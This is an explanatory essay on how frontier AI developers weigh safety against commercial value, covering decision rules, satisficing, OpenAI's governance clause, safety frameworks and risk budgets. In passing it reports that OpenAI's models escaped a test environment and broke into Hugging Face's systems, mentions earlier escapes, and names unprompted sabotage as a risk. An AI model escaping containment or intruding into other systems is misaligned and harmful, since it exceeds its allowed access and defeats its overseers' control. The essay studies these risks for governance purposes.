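# How AI developers trade off safety against commercial value under bounded rationality

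## Safety, security and commercial value, and four rules for choosing between them

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, repeatedly have to decide how much risk to accept for how much gain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, must decide whether to start a large training run, and whether to release a finished model this month or test it for longer. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that much of the danger from frontier AI could stem from a small number of these "go/no-go decisions", and that a company necessarily accepts some level of risk when it makes one.

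Four main accounts describe how developers choose when their goals conflict. In the first, safety ranks above everything else. In the second, a developer puts a price on risk and spends up to that amount on safety. In the third, organisations look for an option that is good enough on every goal and stop when they find one. In the fourth, competition determines the choice, and a developer with rivals close behind has little choice.

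### The three goals

Safety means keeping an AI system from causing serious harm through its own behaviour or through misuse. For example, a model might sabotage the computers it runs on without being prompted, or guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

Security means protecting models, code and computing systems from theft and unauthorised access. The most sensitive item is usually the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. A thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards, so a security failure can become a safety failure as well as a commercial loss.

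Commercial value is what a developer gains from a decision in revenue, funding, market position and speed of further development. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, proposes lost speed as one way to quantify the burden of a safety measure. For example, a measure might be as burdensome as a 20 per cent slowdown of all the developer's computing and labour.

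The literature on risk management separates safety from commercial value, although accidents cost money too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two families of technical standards. General standards for organisations define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers any objective and includes good surprises. Safety standards define it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Koessler and colleagues similarly distinguish societal risks, such as deaths and economic damage, from business risks, such as lawsuits and a damaged reputation. These two kinds of risk overlap only in part. The part of a possible harm that the developer would bear, and therefore counts, is its internalised cost, and the part that falls on others and never enters its accounts is an externality.

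Most conflicts between the goals are mundane. If a safety team delays a release by six weeks to find out whether a new model gives real help with cyberattacks, customers may sign with a competitor. If a company makes researchers go through an approval queue to access its model weights, the weights become harder to steal, but an experiment that used to start in minutes now starts the next day. Safety and security can also conflict, because outside testers find more faults when they have deeper access, but every new account gives a thief another way in.

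The goals also often align. A bank will pay more for a model that does not invent figures or leak client records, and the engineering that makes the model reliable also prevents some harm. But the goals align only on harms that the customer would notice. The bank has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

### Who decides

"The developer" refers to several groups with different powers. Executives set release dates and budgets. Safety and security teams run tests, report what they find and recommend safeguards, but usually don't make the final decision. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and may review major releases. OpenAI's board is bound by a clause under which directors may consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions.

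Redwood Research describes the bargaining between such groups in terms of a "safety budget", the amount of usefulness a developer will sacrifice for safety. In the simplest case, the leaders fully share the safety staff's beliefs and values but are in a hurry, perhaps because they think it would be disastrous if a competitor a year behind caught up. They will use the budget on the measures that remove the most risk for the usefulness lost. When the leaders care less, valuable employees who threaten to quit can still win concessions up to some total loss of usefulness, and if they choose the concessions themselves, they will choose effective ones.

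This no longer holds when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. A company facing criticism from employees with "random unconsidered opinions" will adopt the measures that best placate them for the money, and these may do little for safety. Measures that satisfy a regulator or an outside assessor's audience may also do little for safety. The essay offers reasoning and no data, but it is a useful caution about the rules below, which all treat the developer as a single chooser with a single set of goals, when a company's apparent attitude to risk is sometimes only the outcome of an argument between departments.

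### Three rules for comparing options

Let *V(a)* be the commercial value of an option *a*, and *p(a)* the probability that it leads to a serious safety or security incident. A single probability covers both kinds of incident to keep the notation simple.

Under strict lexical priority, no amount of a lower goal can make up for any loss on a higher one. The developer prefers *a* to *b* if *p(a) < p(b)*, or if *p(a) = p(b)* and *V(a) > V(b)*, so *V* only breaks ties. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only between words that share the first. The best-known philosophical use of the idea is in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), which gives equal liberty lexical priority over the principle that governs economic inequalities.

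Rawls also warned that the lower principles never come into play unless the higher ones have a limited application and set definite requirements that people can fulfil. "Make risk as small as possible" is a poor choice for a higher principle, because a developer can nearly always lower the risk further by building less. A goal such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life", an example of a safety goal from Ziosi and colleagues, is more promising because engineers can meet it and then turn to other things.

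The strict version is extreme in a mathematical sense. Standard decision theory rests on a few axioms about preference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that lexical preferences become possible once one drops the Archimedean axiom. Suppose a developer prefers a successful release to a shelved product, and a shelved product to a serious incident. The axiom requires that some gamble between the successful release and the incident be exactly as attractive as shelving, so there must be some chance of an incident, perhaps a minute one, that the developer would accept for a successful release. A strictly lexical developer would reject even one chance in a trillion if shelving carried no chance at all.

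The threshold rule is less strict and lets the developer choose the most valuable option whose risk is below a fixed limit, maximising *V(a)* subject to *p(a) < t*. This amounts to a lexical ranking whose first principle is a requirement the developer can satisfy. No profit can justify an option above the limit, and further reductions in risk below the limit don't count in an option's favour. Economists have studied such rules for decades under the name "safety first". *Safety First and Hedging* (Telser, 1955), for example, studies them for traders.

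Other industries use such limits routinely. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

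AI developers had no clear limits on risk when Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024. Companies that had thresholds based them on what a model can do, since capabilities are easier to measure than risk. Rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards form the core of a frontier safety framework, the document in which a developer publishes its policy. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set a limit on risk, work out which capabilities would breach it, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They do not want a risk limit to determine decisions automatically, partly because risk estimates are very unreliable and partly because a company that must stay below a limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

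The remaining rule for comparing options is to put a price on risk. If *L* is the loss from an incident, the developer maximises *V(a) − p(a)L*. Any risk is then acceptable if the gain is large enough, and any reduction in risk is worth something. The choice depends heavily on whose losses *L* includes. A developer that counts only its internalised cost can follow the rule exactly and still take risks that would be foolish for society as a whole.

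### Bounded rationality and satisficing

All of this assumes that the decision-maker knows the options, their values and their risks. Herbert Simon observed that decision-makers generally don't, and built a theory on that observation. He coined the term "bounded rationality", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to 1957, for decision-making with limited information, attention, time and computing ability.

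Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), sets out what the classical model of choice requires. The chooser must know every alternative and know, or be able to compute, the consequences of each. The chooser must also be certain how to value those consequences, now and later, and be able to compare them on a single consistent scale, however different they are. Simon had already written in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform such computations in choices of any complexity.

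Simon's interest in the problem went back to his 1934–35 field study of playgrounds in Milwaukee. The city's public works department and its school board ran the playgrounds together and seemed to agree on what they were for, yet they constantly quarrelled over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and paying play supervisors. Simon concluded that they couldn't follow the textbook economic rule, which is to shift money until the last dollar does equal good in both uses, because nobody could measure what a dollar did in either. The public works official saw a playground as green space in a crowded city, while the recreation official saw it as a place where children could play under adult guidance.

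A safety team and a product team looking at the same model have no agreed figure for how much harm another month of testing prevents. Each therefore falls back on a goal it can observe, so the safety team tries to find faults and the product team tries to sign customers. Simon regarded replacing large goals with tangible smaller ones as one standard way for organisations to make an intractable decision tractable. Another is to divide the problem among specialists, who then tend to focus on their own part of it. When Simon and Dearborn examined how businessmen read a case about a troubled company, sales and accounting executives mostly identified a sales problem, and manufacturing executives a problem of internal organisation.

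Another approach is to stop looking for the best option and take the first one found that is good enough on every goal, which Simon called satisficing. The minimum acceptable score on a goal is its aspiration level. Simon's 1955 article scores an outcome separately on each goal and treats it as satisfactory if every score reaches its aspiration level, *Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ*, so the goals don't need a common scale. An AI developer with a minimum value *v* and a maximum risk *r* would examine options one at a time and take the first with *V(a) ≥ v* and *p(a) ≤ r*.

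Simon gives the example of a person selling a house who has decided that $15,000 is acceptable. Offers arrive one after another, and the seller takes the first one of at least $15,000. The seller may accept $16,000 and miss a later offer of $25,000, because the lower offer may need an answer before the higher one arrives. Settling for an acceptable option can also save a lot of effort. In two chess positions that Simon tried, searching for a clearly winning line instead of the best one meant examining fewer than 100 of roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations.

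Satisficing resembles the threshold rule, but a developer under the threshold rule limits risk and then maximises value, while a satisficer sets an acceptable level for each and maximises neither. The satisficer's choice can therefore depend on the order in which it examines options, and Simon admitted that he had no general theory of that order. A satisficer's aspirations rise when good options are easy to find. When good options are scarce, its aspirations fall until something qualifies, unless it first widens the search. Simon allowed that in the long run aspirations might adapt so well that a satisficer would choose the same option as an optimiser that accounts for the resources spent on searching.

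### An invented release decision

In this invented example, a developer has finished a model and can release it now, release it after fixes, or shelve it. A serious incident would cost the developer 1,000 and society as a whole 10,000. The 10,000 includes the developer's own loss, so the externality is 9,000.

| Option | Value | Chance of incident | Value minus the developer's expected loss | Value minus society's expected loss |
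|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | 2% | 80 | −100 |
| Release after fixes | 80 | 0.5% | 75 | 30 |
| Shelve | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A developer with strict lexical priority shelves the model, since only shelving has no risk. With a threshold of 1 per cent, it releases the model after the fixes, because immediate release exceeds the limit and the later release is worth 80, while shelving is worth nothing. This result is fragile, because the developer would shelve the model if the true risk after the fixes were 1.5 per cent and it knew this.

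A developer that prices only its own loss releases now, by 80 to 75. It need not be careless or dishonest to do so, because it has counted everything that it expects to pay. Pricing the whole social loss makes the delay best, at 30 against −100 for the immediate release and 0 for shelving. (The only benefit in the table is the developer's own. Adding what users gain from the model would improve both releases.)

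By waiting for the fixes, the developer gives up 20 units of value to lower the chance of an incident by 1.5 percentage points. The implied price of risk, which is the value that a choice shows the developer will give up for a given reduction in the probability of harm, is therefore at least about 13 units per percentage point. If the developer prices risk at all, it must value the loss, *L*, at 1,333 or more (20 divided by 0.015). Shelving would be the better choice only if *L* were above 16,000, so an outsider who sees the developer wait can infer only that *L* lies between those two figures.

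A satisficer that wants value of at least 70 and risk of at most 2.5 per cent would accept either release, so it takes whichever it examines first. The developer releases the model now if the product team's launch plan reaches the meeting before the safety team's revised schedule, and waits if the schedule arrives first, even though the people and their standards are the same. If the developer raises its value target to 90 after a good year, only the immediate release qualifies. At 120 neither does, and the developer has to find another option or lower its target.

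### Where the accounts part

The four rules respond differently to commercial stakes. Suppose the value of releasing now rises from 100 to 300 and nothing else changes. The lexical developer still shelves and the threshold developer still waits. The developer that prices the whole social loss switches to an immediate release, which is now worth 100 after expected losses, compared with 30 for the delay. A satisficer may not change its choice until its aspirations adjust. Evidence that choices follow the stakes would therefore count heavily against a fixed ranking or limit, but it would not by itself prove that developers calculate a price. Simon, following the economist Gary Becker, makes a parallel point that under many different decision rules, consumers buy less of a good when its price rises, because the price change alters what they can afford.

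The rule a developer uses affects whether people notice a trade-off when they make it. To price risk, someone has to compare a plan worth 100 with a 2 per cent risk to a plan worth 80 with a 0.5 per cent risk. Under a threshold, someone has to check an estimate against the limit, and will know when the limit has cost the company a sale. A satisficer approves the first acceptable plan and may never look at the other one. If the first plan is the riskier one, the company takes on an extra 1.5 percentage points of risk for 20 units of value without anyone having decided that this was a good bargain. Records from before a decision are better evidence of whether people noticed the trade-off than explanations from afterwards.

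Competition is not a separate rule in the example, but it can change the numbers that go into every rule. Suppose a rival is about to launch, so that waiting for the fixes would leave the release worth 40 instead of 80. The threshold developer still waits. The developer that prices only its own loss has a stronger reason to release now, at 80 against 35, and the satisficer with a target of 70 has only one acceptable option left. The developer that prices the whole social loss now shelves the release, because the value of releasing later has fallen to −10. Most people would accept that rivals matter to this extent. On the stronger view that competition decides, what rivals do explains most of what developers do, and developers' own estimates of risk explain rather little. Testing that view takes cases or experiments in which the risk changes while the rival's position stays the same, and others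 in which the reverse happens.

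## The view that safety ranks first

AI companies often write as if safety sets the bounds within which business may operate. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI argue for building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Read literally, such a limit means that no amount of revenue or scientific progress would justify exceeding it.

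Hardly anyone defends the strict ranking, in which commercial value matters only when two options are equally safe. People who say safety ranks first usually want either a risk threshold, below which a company may pursue commercial value freely, or a rule about which reasons may count when safety is at stake. OpenAI has adopted both, so its documents are useful for studying what a ranking can do for a company and what its limits are.

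### Why rank at all

People make release decisions under pressure, with a launch date announced and a competitor about to ship. A developer that prices risk has to argue each case afresh, and those who want to ship can win by talking up the value of shipping. In the invented release decision above, when the immediate launch was given a higher value, the developer that counts the whole social loss skipped the fixes, while the developer with a 1 per cent limit still waited. A sales team could get the first developer to skip the fixes by exaggerating that value.

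A limit gives no such protection against wishful estimates of the risk. Suppose the launch is worth its original 100, but someone lowers the risk estimate from 2 per cent to 0.9. The developer with the limit launches at once, while the one that weighs the social loss still waits, because waiting is worth 30 and launching only 10. Koessler and colleagues warned that a limit on risk rewards low estimates in this way. Ranking safety first therefore stops people from inflating the value of a launch, but tempts them to understate its risk instead.

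Another argument for ranking safety first is that nobody has a good estimate of the loss from an AI catastrophe. In the example, waiting was the right choice over a twelvefold range of losses, but real estimates differ by far more than that. If the company has already set a limit on the chance of harm, nobody at the release meeting has to estimate the loss. The company still has to consider the size of the loss when it sets the limit, because a 1 per cent chance is far too high for a harm that would kill millions and needlessly strict for one that would cost a week's revenue. But it can do this once, before it has a finished model and a waiting customer.

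A ranking is also easier for outsiders to check. Almost any release is consistent with some weighting of risk against commercial value, so a critic who thinks a developer values safety too little can rarely prove it from the developer's choices. But if the developer has promised never to release a model with a certain capability unless specific safeguards are in place, a critic can look for a release that breaks the promise.

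### OpenAI's mission-only clause

The clearest attempt to write a ranking into law came out of OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, while the nonprofit kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

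The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the corporation's charter to direct its board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. On those issues, directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same commitment, and in it Attorney General Kathy Jennings describes the result as "primacy for safety and security".

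The clause gives primacy to the mission, and safety is only part of the mission, so that description is a little generous. Directors may not release a model early to please stockholders, but they may do so because they believe that patients will get better medicines sooner, that the revenue will pay for safety research, or that a careful developer ought to stay ahead of careless ones. Each of these reasons comes from the mission, and each can justify exactly what a stockholder would want. The clause therefore excludes only the aim of pleasing stockholders and leaves the directors to weigh the other reasons. It should matter most when no mission-based reason supports the commercial choice, for example when the only effect of a delay would be to hurt a share sale.

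The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board has a separate power that comes closer to putting safety first. The committee oversees how the whole enterprise develops and deploys models. According to the California Attorney General, it can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if the model meets the risk thresholds that OpenAI requires for release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and is not allowed to sit on the corporation's, but he can attend the corporation's board meetings and see the same information as its directors.

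In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups that had criticised the restructuring reviewed how the arrangement had worked and rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases (Not For Private Gain, 2026). The main evidence was Kolter's testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up models on other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

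The coalition was much less satisfied with OpenAI's compliance with the mission-only clause, and rated the company "potentially noncompliant". Its main reason was that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The coalition also found no public sign that the committee, whose members all serve part-time, has its own staff. It could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

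The testimony is fairly good evidence that the veto works, since Kolter chairs the committee and testified in court. It would be better evidence if he had named the models or the reasons, because the delays may have been trivial. Waiting three days for a missing test result, for example, costs a company almost nothing. The evidence for the rating on the clause is weaker. A serious incident shows that safeguards failed, but the directors may not have considered the share price, or even made the relevant decisions. Not For Private Gain itself recounts that OpenAI employees decided how to test the models, how to supervise them and how soon to resume, whereas the clause applies to the board and the members of its safety committee.

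The third argument for a ranking is that outsiders can check it, but the mission-only clause is hard to check because it governs what directors may consider, which leaves few records. If a director votes to release a model and cites the mission, outsiders cannot tell whether he also considered the stockholders. Minutes of the board's discussions would help, as would the committee's reasons for its two formal delays.

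The structure around the clause also gives directors reasons to think about money. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter then sat on the corporation's board too. Stockholders can vote by a two-thirds majority to remove up to a third of the corporation's directors in any twelve months. The nonprofit itself owns about 26 per cent of the corporation, a stake then worth some $130 billion, and will receive more shares if the corporation's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The committee's members have to ignore finances, but the committee belongs to the nonprofit, whose future budget depends on them. Not For Private Gain worries that the prospect of more shares could tilt the committee towards speed.

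### Who decides what is a safety issue

The clause applies only to "safety and security issues", so someone has to decide which issues qualify. The agreement includes everything the committee does in that phrase, but much of the committee's authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for never publicly explaining how it interprets the phrase, and asks the company to release the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

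How a decision is classified matters more when safety ranks first than under any other rule. A board might have to decide whether to move a tenth of its computing power from safety research to a product launch. If this is a safety issue, the directors must disregard the stockholders' interests. If it is a budget issue, they may give those interests considerable weight. The facts are the same in both cases, so the weight given to a dollar depends on the label. A developer that prices risk avoids this sudden change because it applies the same price to every decision.

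Almost every decision in an AI company touches safety a little. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the models it monitors. Whether to pay for that is both a safety question and one of the company's larger spending questions. The coalition regretted in 2025 that the clause did not explicitly cover lobbying, and in 2026 it asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If directors read the phrase broadly enough to cover all this, they could hardly discuss the business.

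If "safety issue" is instead read narrowly, to mean the final review before a release, the clause doesn't cover much earlier choices that shape the risk, such as how closely to watch a model during a test. Rawls's warning that a higher principle needs a limited application is a reason to accept some narrowing, but not to let the people with commercial targets do it. If management chooses which questions reach the committee, commercial interest can affect the outcome before the clause applies. The ranking is more credible if the committee decides its own scope and publishes it.

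### Anthropic's directors balance

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but its directors have the ordinary duty that comes with that form. They must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in its charter, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. No special rule applies to safety, so a director may openly weigh a delayed release against the revenue it would cost.

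Anthropic tries to influence the balance between safety and commercial value through the way its directors are chosen. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who can elect a growing share of the board, up to a majority. The hope is that the directors they elect will give more weight to the public interest. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

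Anthropic's structure avoids disputes over what counts as a safety issue, because the directors balance competing interests on every issue. But it also gives outsiders a less definite standard to hold them to. An OpenAI director who told a colleague to ship a risky model for the sake of the share price would have broken a written rule, while an Anthropic director who gave the share price considerable weight would have been doing the job as the law describes it. The legal forms don't show which board behaves more cautiously. An Anthropic director appointed by the trustees may weigh safety very heavily, and an OpenAI director who is allowed to consider only the mission may believe the mission requires moving quickly.

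### Safety frameworks as threshold rules

The rankings that developers have written down are mostly in their frontier safety frameworks, which work as threshold rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and defines a High and a Critical level for each. A model reaches the High level in biology, for example, if it gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

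OpenAI may not deploy a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, makes recommendations that senior management can accept or reject, and the board's committee oversees the decision.

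In the notation used earlier, the rule is that once a model's capability passes a stated level, OpenAI may release it only if *p(a) < t*. But *t* appears nowhere in the document. OpenAI describes the capability level in some detail and tests for it, while a group of executives judges whether the remaining risk is small enough. Koessler and colleagues advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds and to derive them from an explicit risk limit. OpenAI follows the first part of this advice but leaves out the risk limit. An outsider can check whether OpenAI tested a model and reported safeguards. It is much harder to check whether the safeguards were sufficient, which is also the question on which people under pressure are most likely to fool themselves.

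The Critical level had its first real test in 2026. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 7 August it determined that a model named Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and on 18 August it announced that it would revise the framework, as Axios also reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that Astra met the Critical threshold. The framework of April 2025 still contained no Critical standard, and Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have settled in advance.

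OpenAI could reasonably answer that it had paused part of its work in August and had specified the safeguards in a different document, which set stricter requirements for isolating and monitoring its models. It also knew more by then than it had in April 2025, when a standard would have rested on guesses about a kind of model that nobody had yet seen. Those guesses might well have missed the faults in the test environments that the Hugging Face break-in exposed.

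Even so, this rule is weaker than it first appears. The halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies a standard, so the company can end it by writing one. The case for a threshold was that someone sets it before knowing which product it will block. A company that sets it with a finished model waiting has lost most of that advantage, even if it acts sincerely.

OpenAI's later documents rely more on case-by-case argument. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, proposes that OpenAI should need structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an organised argument from evidence like those nuclear operators prepare. The company called that an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By 18 November, OpenAI's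 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was describing a safety review that a model must pass at each stage from research to public release. A safety case can deal with the dangers specific to one model, which a general threshold can't, but it also gives a determined team more room to argue.

The legal force of these promises varies too. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under new laws, and said the Preparedness Framework would continue to cover practices that go beyond what those laws require. Not For Private Gain notes that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, and that the new framework omits the promise to stop development at the Critical level. That promise, OpenAI's strictest, is therefore in the Preparedness Framework, which has weaker legal backing.

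### Rivals in the text

The frameworks include provisions for what competitors do, which would be irrelevant under a pure ranking. This is where they have moved furthest from the simple idea that safety comes first.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own safety requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's. This clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Critics paid less attention to another passage, which says that the Safety Advisory Group considers other companies' dangerous models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

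Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception by October 2024. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that this would add little to the risk. It would then press the American government to regulate. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, went further and dropped the pledge to pause development whenever adequate safeguards were missing. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

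In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards to the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant companies adopted them. It warned that whether it adopted these safeguards itself might depend on whether other companies adopted them too.

These clauses don't by themselves show that the companies abandoned the ranking. If the safety of the world ranks first, and holding a model back wouldn't make the world safer, then the ranking gives no reason to hold it back. OpenAI's condition about overall risk fits that reading, as does Anthropic's argument if its factual claim is right.

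But every developer can reason the same way. Suppose five companies each relax their safeguards because each would add only 0.4 percentage points to the world's risk. Together they add about 2 points, and each can truthfully claim that its share was small. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer keeps it from becoming the least protective, but a whole industry following the same rule could settle just above that level. The clauses also make it harder to test whether a developer ranks safety first. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, a developer that puts the world's safety first and one that follows its competitors may do the same thing and give the same explanation. Outsiders can tell them apart only when no such rival exists, or when the developer has to publish the evidence for its exception, as OpenAI has promised to do.

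### The problem of small risks

Even without rivals, a developer that ranks safety first would have to decide how the ranking handles probabilities. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that when harm is possible but not certain, theories that give one kind of reason absolute priority become irrelevant to real decisions, absurdly demanding, or paradoxical.

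A developer can run into all three. If safety takes priority only when disaster is certain, it never takes priority, because no release is certain to end in disaster. If safety takes priority whenever there is any chance of disaster, the developer can release nothing. Even an unreleased model carries some risk, since a thief might steal its weights and it can do harm during testing, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The developer would therefore have to stop training models altogether. The natural way out is to ignore risks below some limit, but that is the threshold rule again, and it leads to the paradox.

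Frank Jackson and Michael Smith set out the paradox in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people and can be stopped only by shooting him. An absolutist holds that one must never intentionally kill an innocent person, but may kill someone who is trying to murder ten others. Nobody is sure whether the skier is innocent. Suppose the absolutist allows the shot if the chance that he is innocent is below 5 per cent. Now suppose there are two skiers on different slopes, each threatening a different ten people and each with an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The absolutist may shoot either skier but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 per cent.

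Model releases have the same structure. If the limit is 1 per cent, a release with a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster is allowed. If the developer makes twenty such releases in a year and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. The cumulative risk exceeds 1 per cent at the third release. A board applying this limit would approve all twenty releases one at a time but refuse them if it had to approve the year's whole programme at once.

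The result also depends on what counts as one release. A developer whose model carries a 2 per cent risk could launch it in four regions in turn, at 0.5 per cent each, and stay within the limit every time. Launching in stages can improve safety, because the company learns from the early stages and can stop. But a limit on each decision would give developers a reason to split a release even if they learned nothing from doing so.

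In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008), Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch respond to Jackson and Smith's paradox by arguing that a moral constraint protects each person separately. On that view, the decision to shoot a skier should depend on the chance that this skier is innocent. The chance that one of the two is innocent doesn't count, because it wrongs nobody in particular. The reply has some force for the skiers, who are different people. It helps an AI developer much less, because the same public is exposed to all twenty releases and each person's risk grows with every one.

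A more practical reply is that the risks are not independent, because a new model often replaces an old one and uses many of the same safeguards. If all twenty releases share a single possible flaw, which would cause a disaster every time or never, the total risk is only 0.5 per cent. If no two of the disasters could happen together, it is 10 per cent. The figure of 9.5 per cent is therefore near the top of the range, and a developer could argue for a lower one, but only with good evidence of a shared cause. New models also bring new capabilities, which add new risks.

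The paradox is a problem for a company policy as well as for a theory of what is truly right, because a rule meant to keep the chance of disaster under 1 per cent fails if it lets that chance reach nearly ten times the limit. A business could accept a rule that is inconsistent at the edges if the total came to only 1.1 per cent.

The best fix is a cumulative risk budget, which limits the total risk over a period. British nuclear regulators set similar limits, which apply to a person's risk over a whole year. A developer would have to hold each of twenty equally risky releases to about 0.05 per cent, a tenth of the risk in the example, to keep the total under 1 per cent. The budget removes the reward for splitting a release into pieces, but someone has to choose the period, and a fairly safe model may have to wait because earlier models used up the budget. It also covers only one company.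 Five developers that each kept to 1 per cent would together run a risk of about 4.9 per cent if their risks were independent.

A risk budget also makes the developer weigh safety against commercial value, which the ranking was supposed to avoid. Suppose a developer has one percentage point of risk left in its budget and three models ready. Model A is worth 80 and B is worth 60, and each uses half a point. Model C is worth 90 and uses the whole point. The developer should release A and B, for a total of 140, and shelve C. In general, it maximises the sum of *V* while keeping the sum of *p* within the budget (adding small risks is a close approximation). It therefore behaves as if each point of risk had a price, which economists call a shadow price. Here the price is between 90 and 120 per point, because A and B each bring in at least 120 per point and C brings in only 90. Safety still ranks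 first in the sense that no profit can enlarge the budget, but within the budget the developer trades risk against commercial value in every decision.

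## The view that safety has a price

On the view that safety has a price, developers constantly trade risk against commercial value, whether or not they have a risk budget. They spend on safety until another dollar would save them no more than a dollar in expected losses. If this view is right, developers will take great care to prevent accidents whose losses they would bear and much less care to prevent accidents whose losses would fall on strangers, even when the same well-meaning people handle both.

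### The cost model

Let *s* be the effort a developer puts into safety, *c(s)* the cost of that effort (including revenue lost to delay), and *p(s)* the probability of a serious incident. *L* is again the loss the developer itself would bear. The developer chooses *s* to minimise

*c(s) + p(s)L*.

More effort lowers the risk, but by less and less as the easy fixes run out. The total cost is lowest where

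*c′(s) = −p′(s)L*.

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, and the right side is the expected loss that this effort prevents. More effort is worth its cost as long as the right side is larger.

Society loses *H*, the whole harm, which includes the developer's loss *L* and everything that falls on others. The level of safety effort that is best for society therefore satisfies *c′(s) = −p′(s)H*. Because *H* is larger than *L*, the developer puts in less effort than this.

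The release decision from earlier fits this model if every 10 units of value given up for safety halve the 2 per cent chance of an incident. The fixes take 20 units, so they halve it twice, to 0.5 per cent. A developer that could choose any amount, and would itself lose 1,000 units in an incident, would give up about 5 units and accept a risk of 1.4 per cent. Society, which would lose 10,000 units, would want the developer to give up about 38 units and reduce the risk to 0.14 per cent. The developer bears a tenth of the harm and accepts ten times the risk that is best for society. That ratio depends on how risk falls as the developer gives up more value, and would be about three if doubling the amount given up always halved the risk.

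With only the three original options, the developer waits for the fixes if *L* is above about 1,333, which is 13 per cent of the social loss. It bears 10 per cent, so it releases now. A developer can make the right choice while bearing only a small part of the harm, and a modest rise in *L* can change its decision.

### What raises the developer's loss

Liability law can make the developer pay for other people's losses. In the example, a one-in-twenty chance of having to compensate the outsiders for their loss of 9,000 would add 450 to *L*, which is enough to make the developer wait. A one-in-thirty chance would add 300, which is slightly too little.

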